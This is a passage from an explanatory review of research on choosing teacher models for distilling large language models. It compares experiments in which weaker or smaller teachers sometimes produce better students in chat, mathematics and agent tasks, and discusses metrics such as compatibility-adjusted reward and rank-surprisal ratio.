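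Gemma-2-9B was a better teacher than Gemma-2-27B for four of the five students. Llama-3.1-70B also beat Llama-3.1-405B for four students, and Qwen2.5-7B beat Qwen2.5-32B for four. Xu and colleagues called this the "Larger Models' Paradox", because the larger models' answers were usually better by the usual standard, the average score from reward models, which developers train to rate answers as people would. That score rose with the teacher's size in every family but Phi-3.

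Some of these gaps are too small to mean much. When Xu and colleagues trained the Minitron student on four random samples of 80,000 requests, its average ranged from 12.5 to 13.4, a spread of 0.9 points. None of the gaps between the two Llama teachers is larger than that. Gemma-2-9B led Gemma-2-27B by 1.4 to 1.7 points for three students, but Gemma-2-27B came out slightly ahead with a bigger student, Llama-3.1-8B (25.0 to 24.0).

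Among capable teachers, size was a poor predictor of how well a teacher worked, but the results don't favour small teachers in general either. Qwen2.5-72B was the best teacher in its family for four of the five students, and Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest teacher of all, was the worst for four.

For two students, the best of the 19 open teachers was the instruction-tuned version of the student itself. Gemma-2-2B scored 12.9 with answers from Gemma-2-2B-it, more than with any larger teacher, and Qwen2.5-3B scored 19.8 with answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. These teachers had been trained further by Google and Alibaba. In the Llama experiment, where the student's own solutions were much worse than the other set, they came from Llama-3.1-8B-Base and so reflected only what the student could already do. Xu and colleagues point out that the finding has no practical use, since a developer who has the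 tuned version doesn't need to recreate it.

These results all depend on a judge's preference between two chat answers, where no answer is simply correct. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the pattern holds in mathematics, which they list as a limitation.

### Teachers that write long reasoning

In 2025, developers began to train small models on the reasoning traces of larger ones. A reasoning trace is the working a model writes before its final answer. It can run to thousands of tokens and includes false starts, second thoughts and checks, so the student learns how to reach a solution as well as the solution itself. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, became the standard teacher for datasets of these traces.

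*Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) tested that choice as part of OpenThoughts, a project to build open training data for reasoning. The researchers divided dataset construction into steps, such as finding questions, filtering them and choosing a teacher. At each step they tried many options with everything else fixed, and kept the best one before moving to the next step. To test an option, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples generated with it and averaged the model's scores on eight benchmarks: three in mathematics (AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and 500 problems from MATH), three in programming and two in science. They ran this procedure separately for maths, code and science questions, and removed any questions that closely resembled test questions.

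The teacher was chosen last, after the decisions to draw 16 answers per question and leave them unfiltered, so each teacher's mistakes stayed in its dataset. The maths questions came from OpenMathInstruct-2 and so derived from the familiar benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, all open models, answered them with the same sampling settings.

| Training questions | Teacher | Maths | Code | Science | All eight benchmarks |
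|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | QwQ-32B | 71.6 | 10.9 | 53.2 | 44.2 |
| Maths | DeepSeek-R1 | 64.8 | 14.9 | 46.7 | 41.6 |
| Maths | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 49.0 | 7.1 | 38.2 | 30.6 |
| Code | QwQ-32B | 58.7 | 29.5 | 44.6 | 44.2 |
| Code | DeepSeek-R1 | 54.7 | 27.2 | 46.5 | 42.3 |
| Code | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 52.1 | 0.5 | 37.2 | 29.0 |

QwQ-32B was the better teacher although DeepSeek-R1 was the stronger model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 9 points higher than QwQ-32B on the programming benchmark CodeElo, 8 points higher on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, and 23 points higher on a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. Guha and colleagues found that students taught by QwQ-32B nevertheless scored higher on average across all eight benchmarks, including those in other subjects, by 2.6 points when trained on maths questions and 1.9 when trained on code questions. On the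 maths benchmarks alone, the student trained on maths questions scored 6.8 points higher with QwQ-32B as its teacher, with standard errors of about one point.

DeepSeek-R1 was sometimes the better teacher. Its student scored 4 points higher in programming when trained on maths questions, and 1.9 points higher in science when trained on code questions. Guha and colleagues also note that their final recipe, with QwQ-32B as teacher, did not give the best science scores. They chose it for its average across subjects and used it to generate their full dataset of 1.2 million examples.

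With Phi-4-reasoning-plus as the teacher for code, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on the three programming benchmarks fell from about 17% to 0.5%. The drop is so large that something other than the teacher's knowledge must have been at fault. The student probably learned a pattern that spoils its output, such as never finishing its reasoning or putting the program in the wrong place, although Guha and colleagues don't report a cause.

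Results from three teachers and one student may not hold for other models. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, tested every combination of 11 teachers and five students. Every teacher wrote reasoning traces for the same 5,000 maths problems, and each student was trained on one teacher's traces at a time. They ran the whole experiment three times, with new traces each time, for a total of 165 training runs. The students were base models, and the scores below are averages over AIME 2025, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and the 500 MATH problems. The teachers are listed in order of their own scores on the same benchmarks.

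| Teacher | Own score | Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 31.2 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 77.2 |
| Qwen-3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 26.4 | 53.4 | 45.0 | 22.0 | 71.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 29.6 | 55.8 | 47.3 | 28.1 | 77.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.3 | 22.9 | 47.9 | 40.7 | 15.2 | 66.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 33.3 | 61.9 | 51.8 | 28.2 | 76.8 |
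| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 33.0 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 27.1 | 77.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 83.4 | 24.4 | 48.4 | 42.7 | 17.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 34.2 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 26.5 | 74.6 |
| Nemotron-Super | 82.3 | 33.0 | 56.4 | 48.3 | 23.7 | 72.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 72.7 | 18.2 | 40.2 | 35.2 | 14.5 | 54.1 |
| Magistral-Small | 71.0 | 30.6 | 52.2 | 47.6 | 22.8 | 68.8 |

All 11 teachers are open models, so the grid compares their strength rather than their openness. It confirms the main OpenThoughts result, since QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 for four of the five students, by 4.7 points with Qwen-2.5-7B. Only the Llama student did better with DeepSeek-R1. Phi-4-reasoning-plus was again the worst teacher, this time for all five students.

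A teacher's own score did little to predict its student's score. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when the orderings agree exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.49 for Qwen-3-14B, 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.24 for Qwen-3-4B, 0.05 for Qwen-2.5-7B and −0.04 for Qwen-2.5-3B. With only 11 teachers, none of these correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero.

The strongest student may be a partial exception. Qwen-3-14B scored 2.5 points higher with DeepSeek-R1 as its teacher than with Qwen-3-8B, while Qwen-2.5-3B scored 4.6 points lower. This suggests that a weak student gets less out of a strong teacher's traces, perhaps because they are too unlike what it would write itself. But every student, including the largest, scored within a point of its best result with Qwen-3-4B-Thinking, the smallest teacher in the grid.

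The two gpt-oss models, open models from OpenAI, allow a fairly clean comparison because they come from one family. The 120b model scored 4.9 points higher than the 20b model on the benchmarks, but all five students scored higher with the smaller one as teacher, by 0.5 to 2.8 points. The result resembles Xu and colleagues' paradox, here in mathematics and with answers a program can check.

Students may learn better from teachers in their own model family, which would explain some of the results in the grid. Four of the five students are Qwen models, and so are five of the 11 teachers, including most of the best ones. But a shared family can't explain everything, because Qwen-3-4B-Thinking was also the best teacher for the Llama student, and Qwen-3-235B-Thinking was a poor teacher for every Qwen student. Yang and colleagues found no simple rule based on size or family.

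### When both teachers are right

A stronger teacher may lose some of its advantage if the answers aren't filtered, or may have an unfair one if filtering leaves it with more questions than the weaker teacher. In *Learning to Reason*, Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems. They took 300,000 maths questions that already had DeepSeek-R1 answers and collected one answer to each from gpt-oss-120b. Another model compared both answers with the known solution. They kept only the 242,000 questions that both teachers had answered correctly, which left one correct answer per question from each teacher, a strict form of matching.

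DeepSeek-R1's traces averaged about 15,500 tokens and gpt-oss-120b's about 3,500. Shmidman and colleagues trained two 12-billion-parameter base models on each set of traces. They counted a test question as solved if any of a model's eight attempts was right (pass@8).

| Student | Benchmark | Score, gpt-oss-120b | Score, DeepSeek-R1 | Tokens, gpt-oss-120b | Tokens, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
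| Mistral-Nemo | AIME 2025 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12,951 | 29,328 |
| Mistral-Nemo | GSM8K | 96.4 | 97.2 | 609 | 3,883 |
| Mistral-Nemo | MATH-500 | 88.8 | 88.0 | 3,456 | 14,293 |
| Nemotron-Nano | AIME 2025 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 7,980 | 20,179 |
| Nemotron-Nano | GSM8K | 97.0 | 97.7 | 375 | 2,010 |
| Nemotron-Nano | MATH-500 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 1,350 | 5,931 |

The scores are nearly equal throughout. The largest gap, on AIME 2025, is two questions out of 30. The students of gpt-oss-120b reached these scores with about a quarter of the tokens on average, which makes them much cheaper to run.

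In Yang and colleagues' grid, by contrast, students taught by gpt-oss-120b scored 6.6 to 12.9 points lower than those taught by DeepSeek-R1. Several differences in design could explain the contrast. Shmidman and colleagues used nearly 50 times as many questions and kept only correct answers. Their measure is also more forgiving, because a student that solves a problem once in eight attempts gets the same credit as one that solves it every time. On GSM8K and MATH-500, most of their scores are so close to 100% that they could hide a real difference in reliability.

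The length of training may matter too. Every student trained for 3,000 steps, or about 11.5 billion tokens. That is roughly 14 passes through the gpt-oss-120b dataset, which is much shorter, and about three through the DeepSeek-R1 dataset. The comparison therefore holds the questions and the computing budget constant, but not the number of times a student trains on each answer. Yang and colleagues' students may have had too few examples to learn an unfamiliar style. Testing both teachers at several dataset sizes, with one measure of accuracy, could settle this.

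One of the students, Nemotron-Nano, had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces. Its loss on new DeepSeek-R1 traces started very low and hardly changed during fine-tuning, while its loss on gpt-oss-120b traces started much higher and fell gradually. The student still reached about the same accuracy with either teacher. The two teachers' own scores in the grid are only 2.8 points apart, so the comparison tests the effect of writing style more than that of teacher strength.

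### Tests with closed teachers

Every teacher discussed so far has been an open model. A few experiments compared closed teachers with open ones, and the closed teacher had no clear advantage in any of them.

Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with six other teachers, using a second set of 100,000 requests, partly written by people, and a single student, Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B. The student scored lowest when trained on GPT-4's answers, with an average of 5.7. It scored highest with Qwen2.5-72B as the teacher, at 16.2, and reached 8.6 even with the lowest-ranked open teacher, Llama-3-70B. They suspect that GPT-4's answers were too short to score well with the judges. Length can't fully explain the result if the length correction in AlpacaEval 2 works as intended, because GPT-4's student also came last on the corrected score (6.6, against 19.2 for Qwen2.5-72B's). But the correction may be incomplete,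 and Arena-Hard's score isn't corrected for length.

It is also unclear whether GPT-4 was the stronger model. Xu and colleagues list it only as "GPT-4 & GPT-4 Turbo", which covers versions from March 2023 onwards. Qwen2.5-72B came out 18 months after the first of these. The result shows, as they concluded, that an open teacher can beat a well-known closed one on chat benchmarks, but it does not separate the effects of strength, age and answer length.

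Guha and colleagues used an earlier OpenThoughts dataset to compare DeepSeek-R1 with Claude 3.7, a closed Anthropic model that could show its reasoning, as teachers. Claude answered 10,000 of the dataset's programming problems, and 5,800 of the answers passed a check. They combined these with the existing maths and science examples in the original proportions. The resulting student scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-R1's on AIME 2024 and GPQA, and slightly lower on MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. No gap was larger than 3.3 points, which is one question on AIME. When Claude answered the science questions instead, DeepSeek-R1's student was ahead by 1.3 to 3.8 points on five of six benchmarks and tied on the sixth.

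The gaps were wider on s1K, a set of about 1,000 difficult questions, for which they also had answers from Google's Gemini:

| Teacher for s1K | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.7 | 95.4 | 63.6 |
| Gemini | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Claude 3.7 | 40.0 | 87.0 | 51.5 |

Claude may well have been the weaker model at math here. Guha and colleagues measured Claude's accuracy on AIME 2024 at 51.3% with the largest thinking budget they tried, lower than the 56.7% that DeepSeek-R1's student achieved. The s1K results are therefore consistent with a stronger teacher producing a better student, unlike the comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B.

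The most striking result for a closed teacher comes from *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*. In this paper, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) applied the OpenThoughts method to agents, models that carry out a task by giving commands to a computer and reading what it returns. Each training example in their project, OpenThoughts-Agent, is a trajectory, the record of a teacher working through one task from start to finish. For each option they compared, they collected 10,000 trajectories and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them. They tested each student on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, which involves repairing faults in Python projects, on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and on OT-TBLite, a set of 100 tasks that they use as a quicker stand-in for Terminal-Bench. Each student tried every task three times.

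The teacher test used the same mix of tasks for all five teachers, combining software faults with questions from Stack Exchange forums about using computers and about Tezos, a cryptocurrency system. The teachers were GPT-5.3-Codex, a closed coding model from OpenAI, and four open models: three GLM models from Zhipu AI and Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot AI.

| Teacher | SWE-Bench Verified (100 tasks) | OT-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average |
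|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3 | 14.2 | 8.2 | 18.6 |
| GLM-5 | 33.0 | 14.3 | 7.5 | 18.3 |
| GLM-4.7, compressed | 28.0 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 18.2 |
| GLM-4.6, compressed | 26.0 | 17.0 | 6.4 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7 | 10.4 | 3.8 | 11.9 |

Raoof and colleagues describe GPT-5.3-Codex as the strongest of the five teachers on these benchmarks, though they don't list its scores. Yet its student scored lowest on all three. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, that student succeeded in 10 of 267 attempts, and GLM-4.7's student succeeded in 23. Those counts are small, but GPT-5.3-Codex's student also came last by more than 4 points on SWE-Bench Verified and by nearly 4 on OT-TBLite, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

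Their choice of GLM-4.7 as the best teacher is less secure. They ranked the teachers by standardised scores, which measure how far each result lies from the average of all five teachers, in units of the spread on that benchmark. This gives each benchmark equal weight and puts GLM-4.7 first. By plain average it is third, within half a point of both Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. Those two were clearly stronger as agents, scoring 40.1% and 46.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 32.7% for a less compressed version of GLM-4.7. Their students scored about 5 points higher than GLM-4.7's on software repair and about 3.6 points lower on OT-TBLite. Among the open teachers, then, stronger ones produced students that were neither better nor worse overall.

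GPT-5.3-Codex differs from the other teachers in openness as well as strength, and openness could have affected the training text. Anyone who runs an open model can record everything it writes, including its reasoning, whereas the owner of a closed model can withhold the reasoning and return only the commands and the final message. Raoof and colleagues do not state whether GPT-5.3-Codex's trajectories included its reasoning. If they did not, its student was trained on the teacher's actions without the reasons for them. This might have mattered less because the 8B students used a chat template for answering without a separate thinking phase, but Raoof and colleagues did not test this. The result is good evidence against choosing a teacher by benchmark scores alone, but only weak evidence that a teacher's strength itself does harm, because the cause could be missing reasoning.

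The table gives one or two comparisons from each experiment, with the scores in the same order as the teachers. Both teachers are open models in the rows marked "strength".

| Experiment | Teachers | Student | Measure | Scores | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toshniwal and colleagues | Llama-3.1-405B, Llama-3.1-8B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B | MATH validation | 37.9, 30.1 | strength |
| Xu and colleagues | Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-2-9B | Minitron-4B | chat average | 12.1, 13.6 | strength |
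| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4, Qwen2.5-72B | Minitron-4B | chat average | 5.7, 16.2 | openness, age, answer length |
| Guha and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | maths average | 64.8, 71.6 | strength |
| Guha and colleagues | Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-R1 | trained on s1K | MATH-500 | 87.0, 95.4 | openness, probably strength |
| Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-3-8B | Qwen-3-14B | maths average | 77.1, 74.6 | strength |
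| Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B | maths average | 29.6, 34.2 | strength |
| Shmidman and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b | Mistral-Nemo-12B | MATH-500, pass@8 | 88.0, 88.8 | mainly style and length |
| Raoof and colleagues | GPT-5.3-Codex, GLM-4.7 | Qwen3-8B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 3.8, 8.6 | strength and openness |

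## Why can a weaker teacher produce a better student?

In fine-tuning, the student learns only from the text of the answers, and two teachers can reach the same result with very different text. Most explanations for the success of weaker teachers therefore concern how well a kind of text suits a particular student. The factors they consider are how probable the text already is under the student, how large the student is, and how the answers are laid out. However, weaker teachers make more mistakes, including some that a check of the final answer misses.

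### Reward adjusted for fit

Xu and colleagues compared the problem to giving primary school children a textbook written for college students. To put a number on it, they measured two things about each teacher's answers: the average score from a reward model, and the student's loss on the answers before any fine-tuning. A high loss means that the answers are improbable under the student, which they took as a sign of poor fit. Their compatibility-adjusted reward (CAR) divides the reward by a quantity that grows with the loss:

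$$\mathrm{CAR}(D,\theta)=\frac{r(D)}{1+\beta\,L(D,\theta)}$$

Here r(D) is the average reward of the answers in dataset D, L(D, θ) is the average loss of a student with parameters θ on those answers, and β is the weight on the loss, which Xu and colleagues set to 3. Suppose a large teacher's answers have an average reward of 10 and a loss of 0.8, and a small teacher's have a reward of 9 and a loss of 0.6. CAR is 10/3.4 = 2.94 for the large teacher and 9/2.8 = 3.21 for the small one, so the small teacher ranks first despite its lower reward.

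This ranking depends on where zero falls on the reward scale. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between answers, so only the differences between rewards are meaningful. If both rewards in the example were 7 points lower, their difference would be the same, but the ranking would reverse, with a CAR of 0.88 for the large teacher and 0.71 for the small one.

Across the 19 open teachers, the rank correlation between CAR and the students' chat scores averaged 0.889, compared with 0.871 for the reward alone. Most of the improvement came from one student, Qwen2.5-3B, for which the correlation rose from 0.746 to 0.811. For the other four it changed by less than 0.02, and for Llama-3.2-3B it fell slightly. With a weaker reward model, the average fell from 0.804 for the reward alone to 0.798 for CAR. Xu and colleagues still describe CAR as better in that case, but it was ahead for only three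 of the five students, by about 0.005 at most.

The student's loss alone was a poor predictor of the results. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, had an average correlation of only 0.43 with them. The quality of the answers also mattered. Xu and colleagues sampled five answers per request from Gemma-2-9B and trained students on either the highest-rated or the lowest-rated ones. Students trained on the highest-rated answers scored about 2 points higher. Both sets came from the same teacher, so their style was probably similar.

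CAR therefore predicts well mainly because the reward does. Xu and colleagues report correlations for the whole ranking but not CAR values for individual teachers, so it is unclear how often CAR ranked the best teacher first. It is also unclear whether CAR ranks Gemma-2-9B above Gemma-2-27B, the kind of reversal they designed it to explain.

### Improbable answers made of plausible tokens

Loss is a flawed measure of fit because it is lowest for text that the student could have written itself, from which it has the least to learn. Yang and colleagues saw this with Qwen-2.5-7B as the student. Traces from Magistral-Small had an average loss of 0.55 per token and led to a score of 47.6, while traces from Qwen-3-8B had a higher loss of 0.65 but led to a score of 52.0. Scores did not keep rising with loss, since traces from gpt-oss-20b had a loss of 1.36 and led to a score of 42.7.

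Yang and colleagues proposed that the best traces are improbable as a whole but consist of tokens that the student ranks fairly high among the alternatives. They call this "informative alignment" and measure it with the rank-surprisal ratio (RSR). The surprisal of a token is its negative log-probability under the student, the same quantity that the training loss adds up. Its rank is 1 if no other token is more probable at that position, 2 if one other token is, and so on. For a trace x with tokens t_k,

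$$\mathrm{RSR}(x)=\frac{\sum_k \min\big(\mathrm{rank}(t_k),\,100\big)}{\sum_k -\log p_\theta(t_k\mid t_{<k})}$$

Lower values are better. The calculation needs one pass of the trace through the student, and no training. Three invented answers of three tokens each show how it works:

| Answer | Token probabilities | Ranks | Average surprisal | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the student's own writing | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.23 | 4.4 |
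| Unusual but plausible | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.54 | 1.3 |
| Foreign to the student | 0.5, 0.01, 0.001 | 1, 15, 90 | 4.07 | 8.7 |

The ratio favours an unusual but plausible answer over the familiar one that a developer would choose by low surprisal alone. Ranks are capped at 100 because the vocabulary is so large that a few very unlikely tokens could otherwise dominate the sum.

Yang and colleagues arrived at the ratio of rank to surprisal partly through a simulation, in which the student's predictions mixed a main pattern of writing with a rarer one it had also learned. Text from the rarer pattern had the lowest average ratio, at 1.30, compared with 1.69 for the main pattern and 2.23 for text that matched neither. The simulation shows that the ratio can pick out text from the rarer pattern, but they assumed, without testing this there, that such text teaches better.

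The evidence for this comes from pairing 11 teachers with five students. The rank correlation between a dataset's RSR and the student's score after training averaged 0.86, and was between 0.82 and 0.92 for every student. The correlation was only 0.49 for average surprisal alone, 0.59 for average rank alone, and 0.33 for the share of correct answers in the dataset. Using 200 traces from each teacher worked as well as using all 5,000.

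These figures may overstate how well the metric works, because they depend on details of the formula. The average correlation falls to 0.70 without the cap or with a cap of 50, and is 0.82 with a cap of 500. Halving the cap to 50 removed more than half of the metric's advantage over average rank, although Yang and colleagues describe the metric as robust to reasonable changes in the cap. Testing on a new set of teachers would better show whether a cap of 100 is a good choice in general.

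They also used the ratio to choose training data, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation. Each of the 5,000 problems had 33 traces, three from each teacher, and they trained each student on the trace with the lowest ratio for each problem. The last column shows the student's best result with any single teacher.

| Student | Random trace | Lowest surprisal | Lowest RSR | Best single teacher |
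|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 27.9 | 28.9 | 34.8 | 34.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 53.9 | 53.3 | 61.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45.7 | 46.4 | 53.2 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 23.5 | 28.5 | 28.2 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 70.2 | 73.4 | 78.6 | 77.4 |

Choosing by RSR was 6 to 8 points better than choosing at random and about as good as knowing the best teacher in advance. Choosing the most probable trace barely helped, except for the largest student. This is good evidence that the ratio measures something that loss alone does not, at least in mathematics.

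A test of teacher selection was less convincing. Yang and colleagues took six of the teachers, calculated RSR from 200 traces each, and chose the teacher with the lowest RSR for each student. This teacher was the best of the six for three students, while the other two scored 1.4 and 1.8 points lower than they did with their best teacher. But the method chose Qwen-3-30B-Thinking every time, and that model also had the highest benchmark score of the six, so the old rule of taking the strongest teacher would have led to the same five choices. The researchers compared their method with choosing the largest teacher, but not with choosing the one that scored highest.

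### The student's capacity

Another explanation is a capacity gap, meaning that the student is too small to reproduce what a much stronger teacher does. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument and reports that small students often benefit more from short reasoning traces, or from a weaker teacher, than from a strong teacher's long traces.

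*Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with its smallest model. After ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture that included long reasoning traces, the 3-billion-parameter model was verbose, repeated itself and sometimes never stopped. Mistral's developers reduced these faults by training the model to match the token probabilities of another reasoning model, Magistral Small 1.2, so the faults came partly from the training method and not only from the student's size.

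Trace length and teacher strength are indirect measures of difficulty, since a long trace may still be easy for a given student. In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) instead measured how probable the student found each answer. Two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, answered about 12,000 MATH problems. For each student, the researchers built one dataset from the most probable answer to each question and another from the least probable. They trained five students for five passes through the data and tested them on ten benchmarks, nearly all in mathematics. The table shows how far ahead the students trained on probable answers were, averaged over the benchmarks. A negative number means improbable answers worked better.

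| Student | Lead after one pass | Lead after five passes | Benchmarks won by improbable answers after five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.5 | 7.8 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 10.9 | 6.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7.6 | −1.0 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0 | −1.5 | 9 |

After one pass, every student did better with probable answers than with improbable ones. After five, the two largest did slightly better with improbable answers, while the two smallest still did far worse with them. Dang and colleagues gave models trained on improbable answers a problem about the tangent of 2023x. The 1.5B model repeated the question and then a wrong answer, the 3B model got stuck repeating one step, and the 7B model solved the problem correctly.

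Improbable answers harm small students much more than they help large ones. Each score is the best of up to 20 checkpoints (saved versions of the model), which makes small differences unreliable. On AIME, the 8B student's advantage from improbable answers is one question out of 30. The students also differ in more than size. The 7B model, for example, had extra pre-training on mathematics, so its results may reflect that training. The pattern holds in the fairest comparison, between the two Qwen3 models, where probable answers are 2.5 points ahead for the 4B model and 1.5 points behind for the 8B model.

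Answer length may also have played a part. Dang and colleagues' selection rule, as written, uses the probability of the whole answer, which falls with every added token. If they applied the rule as written, the improbable answers were probably also longer, and the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of improbability.

They also offer a mathematical account, in which the teacher and the student are simple linear classifiers. If the student starts with weights w_0 and the teacher has weights w_*, a student with enough capacity ends at

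$$\hat{w}=w_0+P_X\,(w_*-w_0)$$

where P_X keeps only the part of the difference that the training examples reveal. A student with less capacity learns only the portion of it that its restricted set of weights can represent. This explains why a small student may gain nothing from a strong teacher, but not why training would do damage. In the equation, training never takes the student further from the teacher than it started. Endless repetition, or the near-total loss of programming ability in the student that Phi-4-reasoning-plus taught, must have some other cause.

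*Training Small Reasoning LLMs with Cognitive Preference Alignment* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether simplifying traces that are too hard for a 7B student improves its accuracy. A large model judged whether each trace was too simple, suitable or too complex for the student, and rewrote the unsuitable ones. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 80.0% with the original traces and 84.0% with the rewritten set. But a version of the method without rewriting reached 83.4%, and did better than the full method on GSM8K and on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. Judging which traces suited the student seems to have helped, and rewriting them added little.

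### The format of the answers

A teacher's usual way of laying out an answer can also affect the student. In the experiment by Toshniwal and colleagues with two formats from Llama-3.1-405B, the shorter one raised accuracy from 40.6% to 44.5%. One of their examples asks how many different lists are possible if Ben throws four identical darts at four identical boards and writes down the number on each board in descending order. In Meta's format, the solution has four steps with headings, the first of which mostly restates the problem. In the shorter format, it goes almost straight to the five possibilities. Average length fell from 331 tokens to 237, or by 28%. (The paper gives the reduction as 40%, which is how much longer Meta's format is.)

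Even when the prompt contained examples of the shorter format, 57% of the teacher's solutions reverted to Meta's format under the model's usual chat template. Leaving out the special markers for the user's and the assistant's turns reduced this to 0.1%. An experimenter who compares two teachers without controlling the format is also comparing their default formats, and the format's effect of 3.9 points is larger than many of the gaps between capable teachers.

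The reason the shorter format helped is less clear. Headings and restatements take up part of the training signal without showing how to solve anything, which may be enough to explain the benefit. Toshniwal and colleagues did not measure how probable each format was under the student, so a better fit to the student could also explain it.

Shorter answers aren't always better, though. When Yang and colleagues chose the longest of the 33 traces for each problem, Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.2 points higher than with random traces, but Qwen-3-4B scored 2.6 points lower. Mistral's developers found that adding long traces to their chat models' training data improved results in science and mathematics but led to rambling monologues in ordinary answers.

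### Correct answers from flawed reasoning

Under all these explanations, a weaker teacher can sometimes produce a better student, but in the matched comparison the 405B model was a much better teacher than the 8B base model. Toshniwal and colleagues suspected that flawed solutions were passing the filter and harming the student.

One of the 8B model's solutions shows the problem. The task is to find the probability of rolling a total of 15 with two eight-sided dice. Only 7 and 8 add up to 15, in either order, so the answer is 2/64, or 1/32. The solution lists the successful rolls as 3 and 12, and 4 and 11, which are impossible on eight-sided dice. Its final answer is still correct because it counts two rolls.

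To find out how common this was, they used four automatic filters. Two were prompts that asked the 405B model to look for wrong steps, and two were minimum scores from a reward model. The filters flagged 6% to 12% of the 405B model's solutions and 45% to 67% of the 8B model's. They then trained the student on what was left of the 8B model's solutions:

| Filter | Examples left | Accuracy on MATH validation questions |
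|---|---|---|
| None | 128,000 | 29.8 |
| Judge, first prompt | 70,000 | 30.3 |
| Judge, second prompt | 72,000 | 29.3 |
| Reward model, helpfulness | 42,000 | 28.1 |
| Reward model, correctness | 49,000 | 30.5 |

Filtering out about half or more of the solutions made almost no difference, although the same student scored 43.6% when trained on 128,000 unfiltered solutions from the 405B model. If flawed reasoning were the main reason for the gap, filtering should have closed much of it.

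The same paper's finding that training tolerates many wrong answers seems to support the same conclusion, but the tolerance held only up to about 20% wrong answers, or 40% when the errors were correct solutions attached to the wrong questions. The filters flagged a larger share of the 8B model's solutions than that, so the tolerance and the suspected harm could both be real.

The filtering test has weaknesses. Each result for the 8B teacher comes from a single training run, and the filters are inaccurate. When Toshniwal and colleagues checked 20 flagged solutions by hand, only about 60% were actually wrong. Filtering also shrank the dataset, which could have hidden a benefit from removing wrong solutions. In OpenMathInstruct-1, four times as much data raised a similar student's MATH score by 4.6 points, so halving a dataset might lower the score by about 2. Even with a few points added to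 offset the smaller dataset, the filtered students would still score far below 43.6%.

Flawed reasoning therefore probably explains some, but not most, of the stronger teacher's advantage. Unequal coverage of hard questions explains part of the gap in this test, but a gap of 7.8 points remained after matching. The 8B teacher was also the same model as the student, so its solutions were already probable under the student, which could learn little from them. This fits Yang and colleagues' idea that an answer can be too familiar, though no one has calculated RSR for these two datasets.

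### Similar results in pre-training

Stronger teachers have also produced weaker students in pre-training, with a different method. The student reads ordinary text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of learning from answers the teacher wrote. Mistral's developers found that Mistral Small 3.1 was a better teacher for this than the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. In later fine-tuning, where the student again matched token probabilities, the stronger teacher was better.

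Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a 1.7B student with 24 teachers. Among the teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, a 1.7B teacher improved the student's results on 15 benchmarks by 4.3% over ordinary pre-training, compared with 3.5% for a 3.8B teacher and 2.8% for an 8B one. Most teachers weaker than the student also helped, as long as the student still learned mainly from the text itself. These results make it more plausible that a mismatch between teacher and student is a general problem, but they can't show which written answers a student should learn from.

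### Choosing a teacher before training

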